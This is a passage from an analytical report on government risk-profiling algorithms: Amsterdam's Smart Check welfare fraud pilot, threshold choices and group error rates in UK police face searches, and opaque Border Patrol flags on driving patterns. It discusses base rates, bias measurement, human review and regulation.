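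Side effects like these are hard to predict. Ionescu and colleagues reweighted 3,000 simulated datasets in which true cases were more common in a minority group (13.5 percent) than in the majority (10 percent). Reweighting narrowed the gap in miss rates, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group, whose miss rate rose from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. Overall accuracy barely changed, so an agency that checked only accuracy and the gap would have thought the correction had done no harm.

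Their models used group membership as an input. Smart Check didn't use nationality, so reweighting could only change how the model treated features correlated with nationality. People of every nationality have assets and addresses, which may be why correcting for nationality also affected parents.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and its flags could now lead to investigations. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for the tool in the national Algorithm Register, gives the dates as April to July, presumably the original plan. According to the entry, one employee would check whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

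In the pilot, the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers had, although it was meant to flag fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely than theirs to lead to a finding. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for the city's social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. The team had wanted about another year to improve the model, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city couldn't say for certain the tool wasn't discriminating.

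### Why it flagged too many people

More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on that training data will give scores that are too high in normal use.

We can estimate the size of the error using odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If only the base rate has changed, then

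corrected odds = odds from the score × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds).

A score of 0.56 gives odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. A training base rate of 50 percent gives odds of 1, and a new base rate of 7 percent gives odds of 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. The corrected odds are 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, so an applicant who just crossed the threshold would have had about a 9 percent chance of being worth investigating. To flag only people whose real risk was above 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

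The 7 percent is the share that caseworkers flagged, and many of those flags were wrong. If the true share was 3 percent, a score of 0.56 would mean a risk of only about 4 percent. The risk could also be higher than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that people who had done nothing wrong got similar scores in the training data and in the pilot. But the ones in the training data had seemed suspicious enough to investigate, so ordinary applicants in the pilot probably got lower scores.

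Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. Fraud was also overrepresented in Rotterdam's training data, at about half of the cases compared with 21 percent in a random sample. This didn't increase the number of investigations there, because Rotterdam investigated the people with the highest scores instead of everyone above a fixed score.

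Amsterdam could have found this fault without investigating anyone. Counting flags doesn't require knowing which ones are right, so the city could have run the model on a few months of incoming applications, without acting on its flags, and compared how many it flagged with how many caseworkers flagged.

### Why the bias reversed

The change in base rate can't explain the reversal. In the earlier example, the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, that was 37 percent of the non-Dutch and 28 percent of the Dutch. If the base rate dropped to 7 percent in both groups and nothing else changed, the model would wrongly flag 35 percent of all non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent of all Dutch applicants. It would be biased against non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what the city found in the pilot.

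Reweighting might have overcorrected. If the bias against non-Dutch applicants was smaller among the 2023 applicants than in the earlier test, a correction sized for the earlier group would have been too large. Something similar happened in one of the simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, where a decision tree had almost no gap in miss rates before reweighting and a gap of 4.3 percentage points afterwards, with the minority group now worse off.

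But overcorrection doesn't explain why the gender bias reversed too. The team hadn't corrected for gender. When the city tested the reweighted model on the earlier applications, it was still biased against men, but in the pilot it was biased against women. Either the applicants had changed, or the way staff judged them had, or the difference was partly luck.

Luck is a serious possibility with so few applications. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women. Women would then be 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1 time in 12. The city was also comparing people by nationality and other characteristics, which made it more likely to find a gap by luck.

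The applicants may also have changed. The earlier test covered people who applied during the pandemic, when some may have lost work for unusual reasons. By the summer of 2023, the mix of applicants and the mistakes they made on their applications could have been different.

The label may also have changed meaning. A flag counts as wrong when an investigator decides that the case wasn't worth investigating. In the earlier test, experts made that decision knowing it wouldn't affect the applicant, but in the pilot it could affect someone's income. If investigators in real cases were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, fewer flags on those applicants would count as wrong, and the model would look biased against Dutch applicants. The caseworkers' flags also showed bias against women and Dutch nationals, and those figures presumably came from real investigations too. This is only weak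 evidence for the explanation, since the caseworkers and the model might have made similar mistakes.

The city could have tested the last explanation by giving a second group of experts the pilot cases without telling them the applicants' nationality or gender. Running the original model on the pilot applications would help show whether reweighting was responsible. But if the city investigated only the applications that the reweighted model flagged, nobody would know whether the original model's other flags were right.

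A larger comparison would also have helped. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment* describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications as the model during the pilot. But Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. Assigning each application at random to the model or a caseworker would have avoided this problem.

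### An audit that the city ran for journalists

Outsiders know this much about Smart Check because Amsterdam allowed an unusual audit. Lighthouse Reports requested documents, code and data in January 2023, and the city promptly handed over the code and documentation. It later shared several versions of the model, so the journalists could invent an applicant and see how the model scored them.

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European data protection law prevented the city from sharing the records of real applicants. The journalists instead wrote tests and sent the code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and sent back totals, including counts of right and wrong flags by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The city supplied these totals for the training data, the earlier test and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting.

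For Amsterdam, the journalists had outcomes only as totals, without individual records. They could count wrong flags for women and for non-Dutch applicants, but couldn't tell how the model treated non-Dutch women in particular. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave such combined groups worse off. In Rotterdam, the journalists had individual records but no outcomes, so they could see who got high scores but not whose scores were wrong.

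The method also requires trusting the city, which could have sent back false numbers. The journalists saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. They were more concerned that the city couldn't reproduce some of its own work. It couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain. The conclusions stayed the same, but small gaps between groups are hard to interpret when repeating the analysis changes the figures.

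An independent body, such as a court of audit, could run the journalists' code instead, so that the agency being tested wouldn't produce the results itself. Agencies could also save the exact data and code behind every published test. Even without these improvements, outsiders learned far more about Smart Check than Eticas could learn about VioGén from interviews and public records.

### Did the process work?

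One can see the pilot as a success for careful testing. The city set goals for the model, checked whether it met them, and stopped the pilot when it didn't. By then the model had scored fewer than 1,600 live applications, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which is less than the €2.4 million a year the city had hoped to save.

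Some people who worked on Smart Check regret that it ended. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why algorithms should have to meet a higher standard than people. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but had postponed it several times by 2025.

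The critics think the city should have stopped much earlier. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents people on welfare, persuaded the city to use fewer features and to drop age. But in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. De Zwart objects to judging people by data about others' past behavior, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased model. He also asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

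The pilot weakens the practical case for this tool, though it can't settle whether such profiling is ever acceptable. Even if the reversed bias was a fluke, Smart Check flagged more people and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to flag. A higher threshold would have meant fewer investigations. It might also have made each flag more reliable, but the city would have had to run another test to confirm that. Berkers and Chen are right that stopping the pilot left the caseworkers' bias in place. The city could work on that bias without an algorithm, for instance by checking a random sample of caseworkers' decisions.

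Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser who had supported the project, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

### Dutch rules since the pilot

The Netherlands hasn't settled whether governments should use risk profiling at all. Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) calls for a ban on it in policing, social security and migration. The accompanying study, *Automating Suspicion* (2026), reports many failures and strikingly little published evidence that risk profiling works.

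Two members of the Dutch parliament, Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, want to regulate risk profiling instead. Their proposal, *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, calls for a law requiring both qualitative and quantitative tests of the government's risk-profiling algorithms. They argue that profiling can make social services more effective and affordable. Smart Check had been through a human rights assessment and a bias test before the pilot, so the tests required by such a law would have revealed its faults only if they also included checks in live use.

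Dutch experts are also working on a technical agreement on how to test profiling algorithms for discrimination. *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) warns that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far statistical measures of fairness match the legal test. An agency might equalise wrong flags across groups, as Amsterdam tried to do, and still not know whether its model is lawful.

Existing safeguards depend on officials using them. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the national guidelines on algorithms are often unknown or too complex, and that entries in the Algorithm Register are incomplete. The Smart Check entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use. It still lists fairer treatment and better selection than by staff among the tool's advantages, and does not mention what happened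 in the pilot.

Algorithms meant to help people need checking too. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used one to find parents who may have to repay a lot of child care benefit, so it can offer them a personal adviser. More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, most of them found by the algorithm. In 2025 the national Court of Audit reported serious flaws and worried that the agency could use what parents told their advisers against them, because staff who investigate abuse could read the advisers' notes. The agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not entered it in the register, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026).

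## UK police face searches: how a threshold setting hid and then exposed unequal errors

British police forces use software to search custody photographs for a suspect's face. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the software was more likely to return the wrong person in searches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. They raised its match threshold, which greatly reduced this bias but also removed most of the search results. Police reversed the change a month later.

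### How a face search works

Police start with a picture of somebody they can't identify, usually from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. The software finds the face in this "probe" image, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different templates for photographs of different people. The software compares the probe's template with the template for every photograph in the collection being searched and gives each pair a similarity score. It then returns the highest-scoring photographs above the threshold.

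The score helps estimate whether two photographs show the same person, but like a COMPAS score, it isn't a probability. Each company uses its own scale, so one product's threshold might be 0.8 and another's 3,500.

British forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests on this software. A trained operator examines the returned photographs and passes any that seem to match to the investigating officer, who must look for other evidence before acting. The database includes many people whom police never charged with a crime, as Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, and any of them can turn up as a false match.

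### Why a bigger collection produces more false matches

A search can go wrong in two ways, and testers measure them on separate sets of searches:

true positive identification rate = searches that return the right person / searches for people who are in the collection

false positive identification rate = searches that return anybody / searches for people who aren't in the collection

The second rate counts searches, so a list with one wrong face counts the same as a list with fifty. Each search also involves a comparison with every photograph in the collection. NIST therefore distinguishes this rate from the false match rate, which is the chance that a single pair of photographs of different people scores above the threshold. If that chance is p for every pair, and the collection has N photographs, then

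false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

In the laboratory test described below, 2.7 percent of searches for people who were not in the collection returned a match at a threshold of 0.8. The collection had about 180,000 photographs, so p was about 1 in 6.6 million. The table shows the formula's results for larger collections with the same p.

| Photographs in the collection | Expected false matches per search | Searches returning at least one |
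|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 0.03 | 2.7% |
| 1 million | 0.15 | 14% |
| 5 million | 0.76 | 53% |
| 19 million | 2.9 | 94% |

The last row is almost certainly too high for the police database. Before the chiefs raised the threshold, only 56 percent of searches returned any possible match, right or wrong. The formula treats all pairs of strangers as equally easy to confuse, but some people have many lookalikes and others have none. Most people arrested are also white men, whom this software rarely confuses with one another. Still, the error rate does rise with the size of the database, so the rate on 19 million photographs is probably much higher than the rate measured on 180,000.

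### The laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of a Cognitec product, the version police were using.

The test used photographs of 401 volunteers aged 12 to 76. Most came from agencies that supply actors and extras, and the youngest were police cadets. The pictures included custody-style portraits, indoor and outdoor snapshots, and selfies. The laboratory hid the volunteers' reference portraits among about 180,000 real custody photographs from the Metropolitan Police, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. "Asian" here mainly means people of Indian, Pakistani or Bangladeshi background. The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the collection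 and 3,914 for people who weren't.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Of the other three, it ranked the right photograph second in two and couldn't process the image in the third. However, without a threshold, every search for a person who isn't there also returns somebody, which is a false match.

The next table gives the results at five thresholds. The second column is the true positive identification rate and the columns after it are false positive identification rates, all in percent.

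| Threshold | Right person found | False: everyone | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Asian men | Asian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 38.5 | 15.8 | 20.9 |
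| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 8.4 | 14.9 | 26.8 | 71.6 | 38.6 | 48.0 |

An auditor who tested only at a threshold of 0.9 would see no false matches for anyone and might conclude that the software treated everyone equally. At 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04 percent for white people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 5.5 percent for Black people. It was 3.8 percent for women and 1.5 percent for men. Among Black people, the gap between the sexes was much larger, at 9.9 percent for women and 0.4 percent for men. The rate was 5.2 percent for people in their twenties and 0.1 percent for those aged 42 and over.

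The Home Office and the police refuse to disclose the threshold they use. But the Home Office says that at this threshold the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the collection. In the table, the rate is 97.4 percent at 0.85 and 99.0 percent at 0.8, so the threshold is probably 0.8 or slightly lower. The Home Office also says the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances", which is a mild description of gaps that the laboratory found at 0.8 and at both lower thresholds.

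Large gaps in error rates between groups aren't unusual in face recognition. In a 2019 study of many companies' algorithms, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Rates of missed matches differed much less, often by a factor of less than three.

### How far to trust the group figures

Journalists widely reported that the software returned false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That ratio is 9.9 divided by 0.1, and the 0.1 is very uncertain. The standard error for white people is as large as the rate itself, which happens when all the errors come from one volunteer. If a second volunteer had produced as many errors, the ratio might have been 50. It is still a solid finding that Black women had more false matches, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

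The ratio also shrinks as the threshold falls, from about 12 at 0.75 to 5 at 0.7, even though the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57. Someone could therefore make the software look fairer by choosing a lower threshold and reporting only the ratio. With no threshold, the top-ranked wrong faces in the test were divided fairly evenly among the six groups, from 13 percent white men to 20 percent Black women, but every search for an absent person returned someone.

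The photographs were also much better than most police images. The faces were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook some pictures when the subject moved or blinked. A frame from a shop camera may be blurred and taken from above. The laboratory acknowledges that poor images can change the scores and that police may need a different threshold for them.

The balanced test collection also matters, because most false matches are between people of the same sex and ethnic group. If the national collection had the same mix as the arrest figures the laboratory quotes, about 1 percent of its photographs, or some 190,000, would show Black women, about six times as many as in the test. About 13 million would show white men, more than 400 times as many. White men would therefore gain far more possible lookalikes, and the gap between groups could be narrower in real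 searches than in the laboratory.

A false match in these searches harms someone whose photograph is in the collection and who may have no connection with the crime. The laboratory estimated which groups these people would come from if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men made up 27 percent of the top-ranked wrong faces, compared with 7 percent of arrests. Black women made up 9 percent of the wrong faces and 1 percent of arrests, while White men made up 29 percent of the wrong faces and 69 percent of arrests. If police had searched for each group equally often, Black women would have made up 37 percent of the wrong faces. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias does.

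### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

The bias was known before 2025. The journalists Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that Home Office tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The laboratory's results reached police chiefs in September 2024, more than a year before the public saw them.

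The National Police Chiefs' Council responded by ordering a higher threshold. According to its documents, this significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. But the share of searches returning a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent, and forces complained about losing investigative leads. The documents describe a "once effective tactic" that now gave "results of limited benefit". The old threshold was restored the following month.

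The police reasonably argue that a possible match is only a lead, and that checking a wrong one may take an officer a few minutes, whereas missing the right one could leave a rapist free. Officers can reject a bad candidate on the list, but they can't consider someone the software left out. Police also use these searches to identify missing people and the dead.

Pete Fussey, a professor who reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, calls convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also points out that false matches waste police time, which weakens the police's argument that the searches are useful.

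The fall from 56 to 14 percent doesn't show how many useful leads police lost. Suppose real images were as good as the laboratory's and the new threshold was 0.9. Out of 100 searches, at most 14 would have found the right person after the change. The software finds about 92 percent of people at that threshold, so at most 15 of the people police were looking for would have been in the collection. At least 41 of the 56 lists produced at the old threshold would therefore have contained only wrong people. Police would have lost about one correct lead per 100 searches and avoided dozens of false ones.

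If real images were much worse than the laboratory's, true matches would have had lower scores and many of the 42 lost lists could have included the right person, so the police would have been right to complain. Police could find out how often the lost leads were correct by taking old cases in which other evidence later confirmed or ruled out the match, and counting how many of each kind the higher threshold would have removed. They have published no such figures, so their claim that the higher threshold hurt investigations remains untested.

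The higher threshold wouldn't have made the software equally accurate for everyone either, because it moved the inequality from false matches to missed ones. At 0.9, the software found 97.9 percent of the Asian volunteers who were in the collection, 91.3 percent of the white volunteers and 86.9 percent of the Black volunteers (83.0 percent of the Black men). A missed match helps the suspect but harms the victim, and victims of some crimes often belong to the same group as the offender. Still, investigating an innocent person seems a more direct harm than a search that finds nobody, because police can look for the offender in other ways.

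The chiefs made this choice without telling the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had heard about the bias only the previous week. She called this disappointing because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

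### Does human review correct the errors?

The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. An operator compares the faces, an investigating officer looks again, and neither may act on the match alone. After the tests, the police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of these rules. But the laboratory tested only the algorithm, so its results don't show how many false matches the reviewers catch.

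False matches can be hard to catch because the software has picked the most similar faces out of 19 million, so even a wrong candidate may look very much like the suspect. A second reviewer adds little if they trust the first. Suppose operators wrongly accept 100 out of 1,000 false matches. If the officers who see those 100 judge them independently and are equally careful, about 10 get through, but all 100 do if the officers assume the operators are right.

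Review can also reduce the number of errors without making them more equal. If reviewers rejected nine out of ten false matches in every group, the rates at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 9.9 to 0.99 percent for Black women and from 0.1 to 0.01 percent for white women, but the ratio between the two rates would stay the same. To reduce that ratio, reviewers would have to reject a larger share of false matches for Black women than for white women, and neither the Home Office nor the police have offered evidence that they do.

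His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, examined the process at the Home Office's request and reported on 11 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes its main findings on these searches, officially called retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some didn't make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action.

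The inspectors also found that users had uploaded blurred images and images with several faces, which made the results less reliable. They confirmed that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so searches could falsely match people who should no longer have been in the collection.

These findings don't give an error rate, and "a small number of cases" may be a tiny share of the total. But they contradict the Home Office's assurance that officers always look for other evidence. They are also more direct evidence of automation bias than the Spanish officers' habit of accepting VioGén's ratings, because the inspectors found officers acting on matches without the required checks.

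According to inspection figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), police ran 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74 percent of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. That percentage includes searches that returned only the wrong people, so it is not a success rate. A lower threshold would raise it even if police identified no more offenders.

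The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, found similar weaknesses when it examined five forces. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces followed the rules less well in these searches than in live face recognition, where cameras scan passers-by. The regulator wanted better training and senior oversight, clear records of whose data police use and where it comes from, and checks that the systems are accurate and fair.

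### Wrongful arrests

Wrongful arrests in the United States show how human review can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases by March 2026 that followed a false face match. In one, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, though surveillance footage showed that the suspect wasn't pregnant. Anyone who compared the footage with Woodruff could have seen the mistake, so preventing her arrest didn't require a better algorithm.

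Nine is a minimum, because it includes only cases that became public. We also can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many searches American police ran and how many arrests followed.

British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, according to the police chiefs' documents. But nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and those questioned and released may never learn that a face search was the reason. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said after the inspection that police weren't logging their use of these searches, and if she is right, forces may be unable to count their own mistakes.

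The best-known British case involved live cameras instead of the custody database. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says that after a false match, police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. They didn't arrest him, but he brought a legal case against the Metropolitan Police.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory tested it in the same way and on the same volunteers, and the results were much better. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that the right photograph came first in all 3,513 searches for people in the collection. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981, and the highest for a wrong one was 3,051. Any threshold between those two scores gave no errors of either kind, and so no differences in error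 rates between groups.

Differences reappeared outside that range. At a threshold of 2,010, where 5 percent of searches for people not in the database returned someone, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women. The laboratory couldn't rule out chance for this gap, but it did find a statistically significant difference by age. At a very strict threshold of 7,727, the algorithm found 95.3 percent of Black men and 90.2 percent of Black women, a difference probably not due to chance. The old algorithm was worse at finding Black men than Black women at its strictest threshold, so the new one may miss different people.

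In tests with good photographs and a collection of 180,000, the new algorithm made no mistakes over a range of settings. The Home Office now describes it as "without bias", which goes further than these results support, because at those settings there were no errors to compare.

The larger national collection will probably not undo this result by itself. At the lower thresholds, the false positive rate halved with about every 145-point increase in the threshold. If that pattern continues, a threshold of 3,500 would give a rate of roughly 0.004 percent in the test collection. Multiplying by 105 to account for the size of the national collection gives about 0.4 percent. This is a rough extrapolation, but it leaves a comfortable margin. The same calculation for the old algorithm at a threshold of 0.85 gives about 19 percent.

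Poor images are a more serious worry. If true matches from security cameras score below 3,500, a strict threshold will again remove leads that police want, and they will again be tempted to lower it. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test does not rule this out. In it, the Home Office promises to base the recommended settings on the laboratory's results and other evidence and to monitor the system in use, but lets police consider changing the settings nationally "as a matter of operational policy". Testing both algorithms on a large sample of real probe images, with outcomes confirmed by other evidence, would show how likely a strict threshold is to remove true matches.

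Two other British tests also found that the choice of threshold can determine whether differences between groups appear. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* covers NEC software used by the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, and describes the study for which the volunteers' photographs were first collected. It reports no variation between groups in searches of stored images, and no significant variation in live recognition at some settings. *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* reports no significant differences at the higher two of three thresholds for another live system.

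In December 2025 the Home Office expected the Idemia algorithm to be in operation during 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, said forces could start to introduce it "from next year". The new algorithm still isn't available to forces, more than two years after police chiefs learned of the bias.

Updating the software earlier might have helped. Cognitec's current version is 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that upgrades since version 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The laboratory's report covers only the older version, so it can't be used to check this claim.

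### The planned law

Britain has no single law on police face recognition. The inspectors concluded that legislation hadn't kept up with the technology and that forces struggled to understand the legal basis for their searches and the safeguards they needed.

The government announced plans for such a law on 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported. Under the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), the law would set out specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies that use face recognition and similar tools. A new independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. It could monitor whether forces follow the rules and, in extreme cases, seek an injunction to stop them using a system. Police would also have to follow a legal code of practice, and the technology would need rigorous independent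 testing for bias by age, sex and race.

When the chiefs reversed their decision, the independent laboratory had already found the bias, told them about it and shown that a higher threshold reduced it, so a duty to test would not have prevented what happened in 2024. The announcement includes no duty to publish thresholds or to repeat the tests when police change them, though the code of practice could add both. A test passed at one threshold is of little use to the public if police can secretly switch to another. The new body would need to know the threshold in use, the error rates for each group at that threshold, and how many of the resulting leads turned out to be wrong.

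## US Border Patrol's flags on driving patterns: a system outsiders cannot test

Outsiders who examined VioGén and Smart Check could count at least some outcomes. The US Border Patrol flags drivers whose trips make agents suspect smuggling, but it has not published its criteria or how often its flags are right. Most of these drivers never learn they were flagged, because the officer who stops them gives another reason for the stop.

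For the Associated Press report *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) interviewed eight former officials, who spoke anonymously, and read thousands of pages of court and government documents. The Border Patrol's monitoring programme began about a decade ago and now reaches far from the border, to cities such as Chicago and Detroit.

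### From a camera to a traffic stop

Cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each number plate and records it with the location. The Border Patrol runs some of these cameras, often hiding them in traffic barrels, and also uses records from other agencies and private companies. For a time, it had access to at least 1,600 cameras in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety.

According to the former officials, agents use these records to work out a vehicle's "pattern of life", and an algorithm flags unusual patterns for a person to inspect. Agents have treated short trips to the border region, back roads and rental cars as suspicious. Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines a quick turnaround or an odd route.

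If Border Patrol agents want a driver stopped, they can message local police, who look for a traffic violation. Officers call these "whisper stops". In March 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to south Texas, stayed overnight and attended a business meeting. On his drive home, deputies in Bexar County stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, supposedly for drifting out of his lane. They held him for over an hour, searched his truck and found nothing.

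In February 2025, police stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had requested that stop too. Gutierrez Lugo drove for a company that carries parcels to families in Mexico. The search turned up no contraband, but an officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which his employer said came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually stopped trying to seize the money and the truck.

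The Border Patrol also looks at people's finances. 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported in September 2026 that units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams pass this information to local police. Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* describes how Montana police stopped Kyle Olson in May. An analyst had told them about "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", but the official reason for the stop was an obstructed number plate. Olson had marijuana products in his car, which The New Republic says came from his job at a licensed cannabis farm in California. Authorities charged him with driving under the influence and intending to distribute the marijuana.

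### What is documented and what is inferred

The cameras and the tips are well documented. Tau and Burke obtained dozens of permits for cameras in Arizona and Michigan, and a photographer found most of the hidden equipment in Arizona still in place. They also obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies traded tips, often about little more than a quick trip to the border region.

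A trial confirmed how police used one of these tips, and on 28 September 2026 a federal jury found Bexar County liable for violating Schott's rights. Putman (2026), in *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*, reports that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott hadn't committed the traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The jury did not assess how well the flags predict smuggling.

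There is less evidence about the algorithm. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, told Congress that its system compares plates with "hot lists" to help identify travel patterns linked to border crime. The claim that software also picks out unusual patterns comes mainly from the former officials. An analyst might have noticed Schott's trip without an algorithm. Charles (2026) writes in *Federal Jury Shatters Texas Sheriff’s Illegal AI Spying Scheme* that Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, knew the source of the tip only as "Kiki" and believed Kiki worked at a federal intelligence centre.

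The financial flags may not come from a predictive algorithm either. An analyst reviewed Olson's records, and nobody has shown whether software selected him first. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* quotes the agency's description, "intelligence-informed analysis". That phrase could mean a trained model, a list of rules or an agent searching a database.

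Some stops over suspicious travel patterns may have nothing to do with the Border Patrol's programme. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2026) describes how an officer stopped Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025, claimed to be from the FBI and told her that she had suspicious travel patterns. Stanley says only that the stop may be linked to the Border Patrol. Flock also advertises software that looks for suspicious travel patterns, so the alert could have come from a different system.

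Knowles also remembers the officer saying he thought she was lying about having been in New Orleans, because his system showed no sightings of her car there. She satisfied him with a leaflet from a whiskey museum. If her account is right, he treated a gap in the records as evidence, when it may only mean that no camera read her plate.

The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) describes plate readers in Southern California that appear to belong to the Border Patrol. Stanley recounts one encounter from the article, in which officers at the border questioned a grandmother about the time she spent at casinos. Records of her driving apparently prompted the questions, but that is also an inference.

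### Why nobody outside can calculate an error rate

CBP says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, under a "stringent, multi-layered policy framework". The agency has published no accuracy figures. A former agent who worked on the programme in California told Tau and Burke that once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious, the programme found contraband 85 percent of the time. An official from another part of the Border Patrol didn't know of any successful stop based on plate patterns alone.

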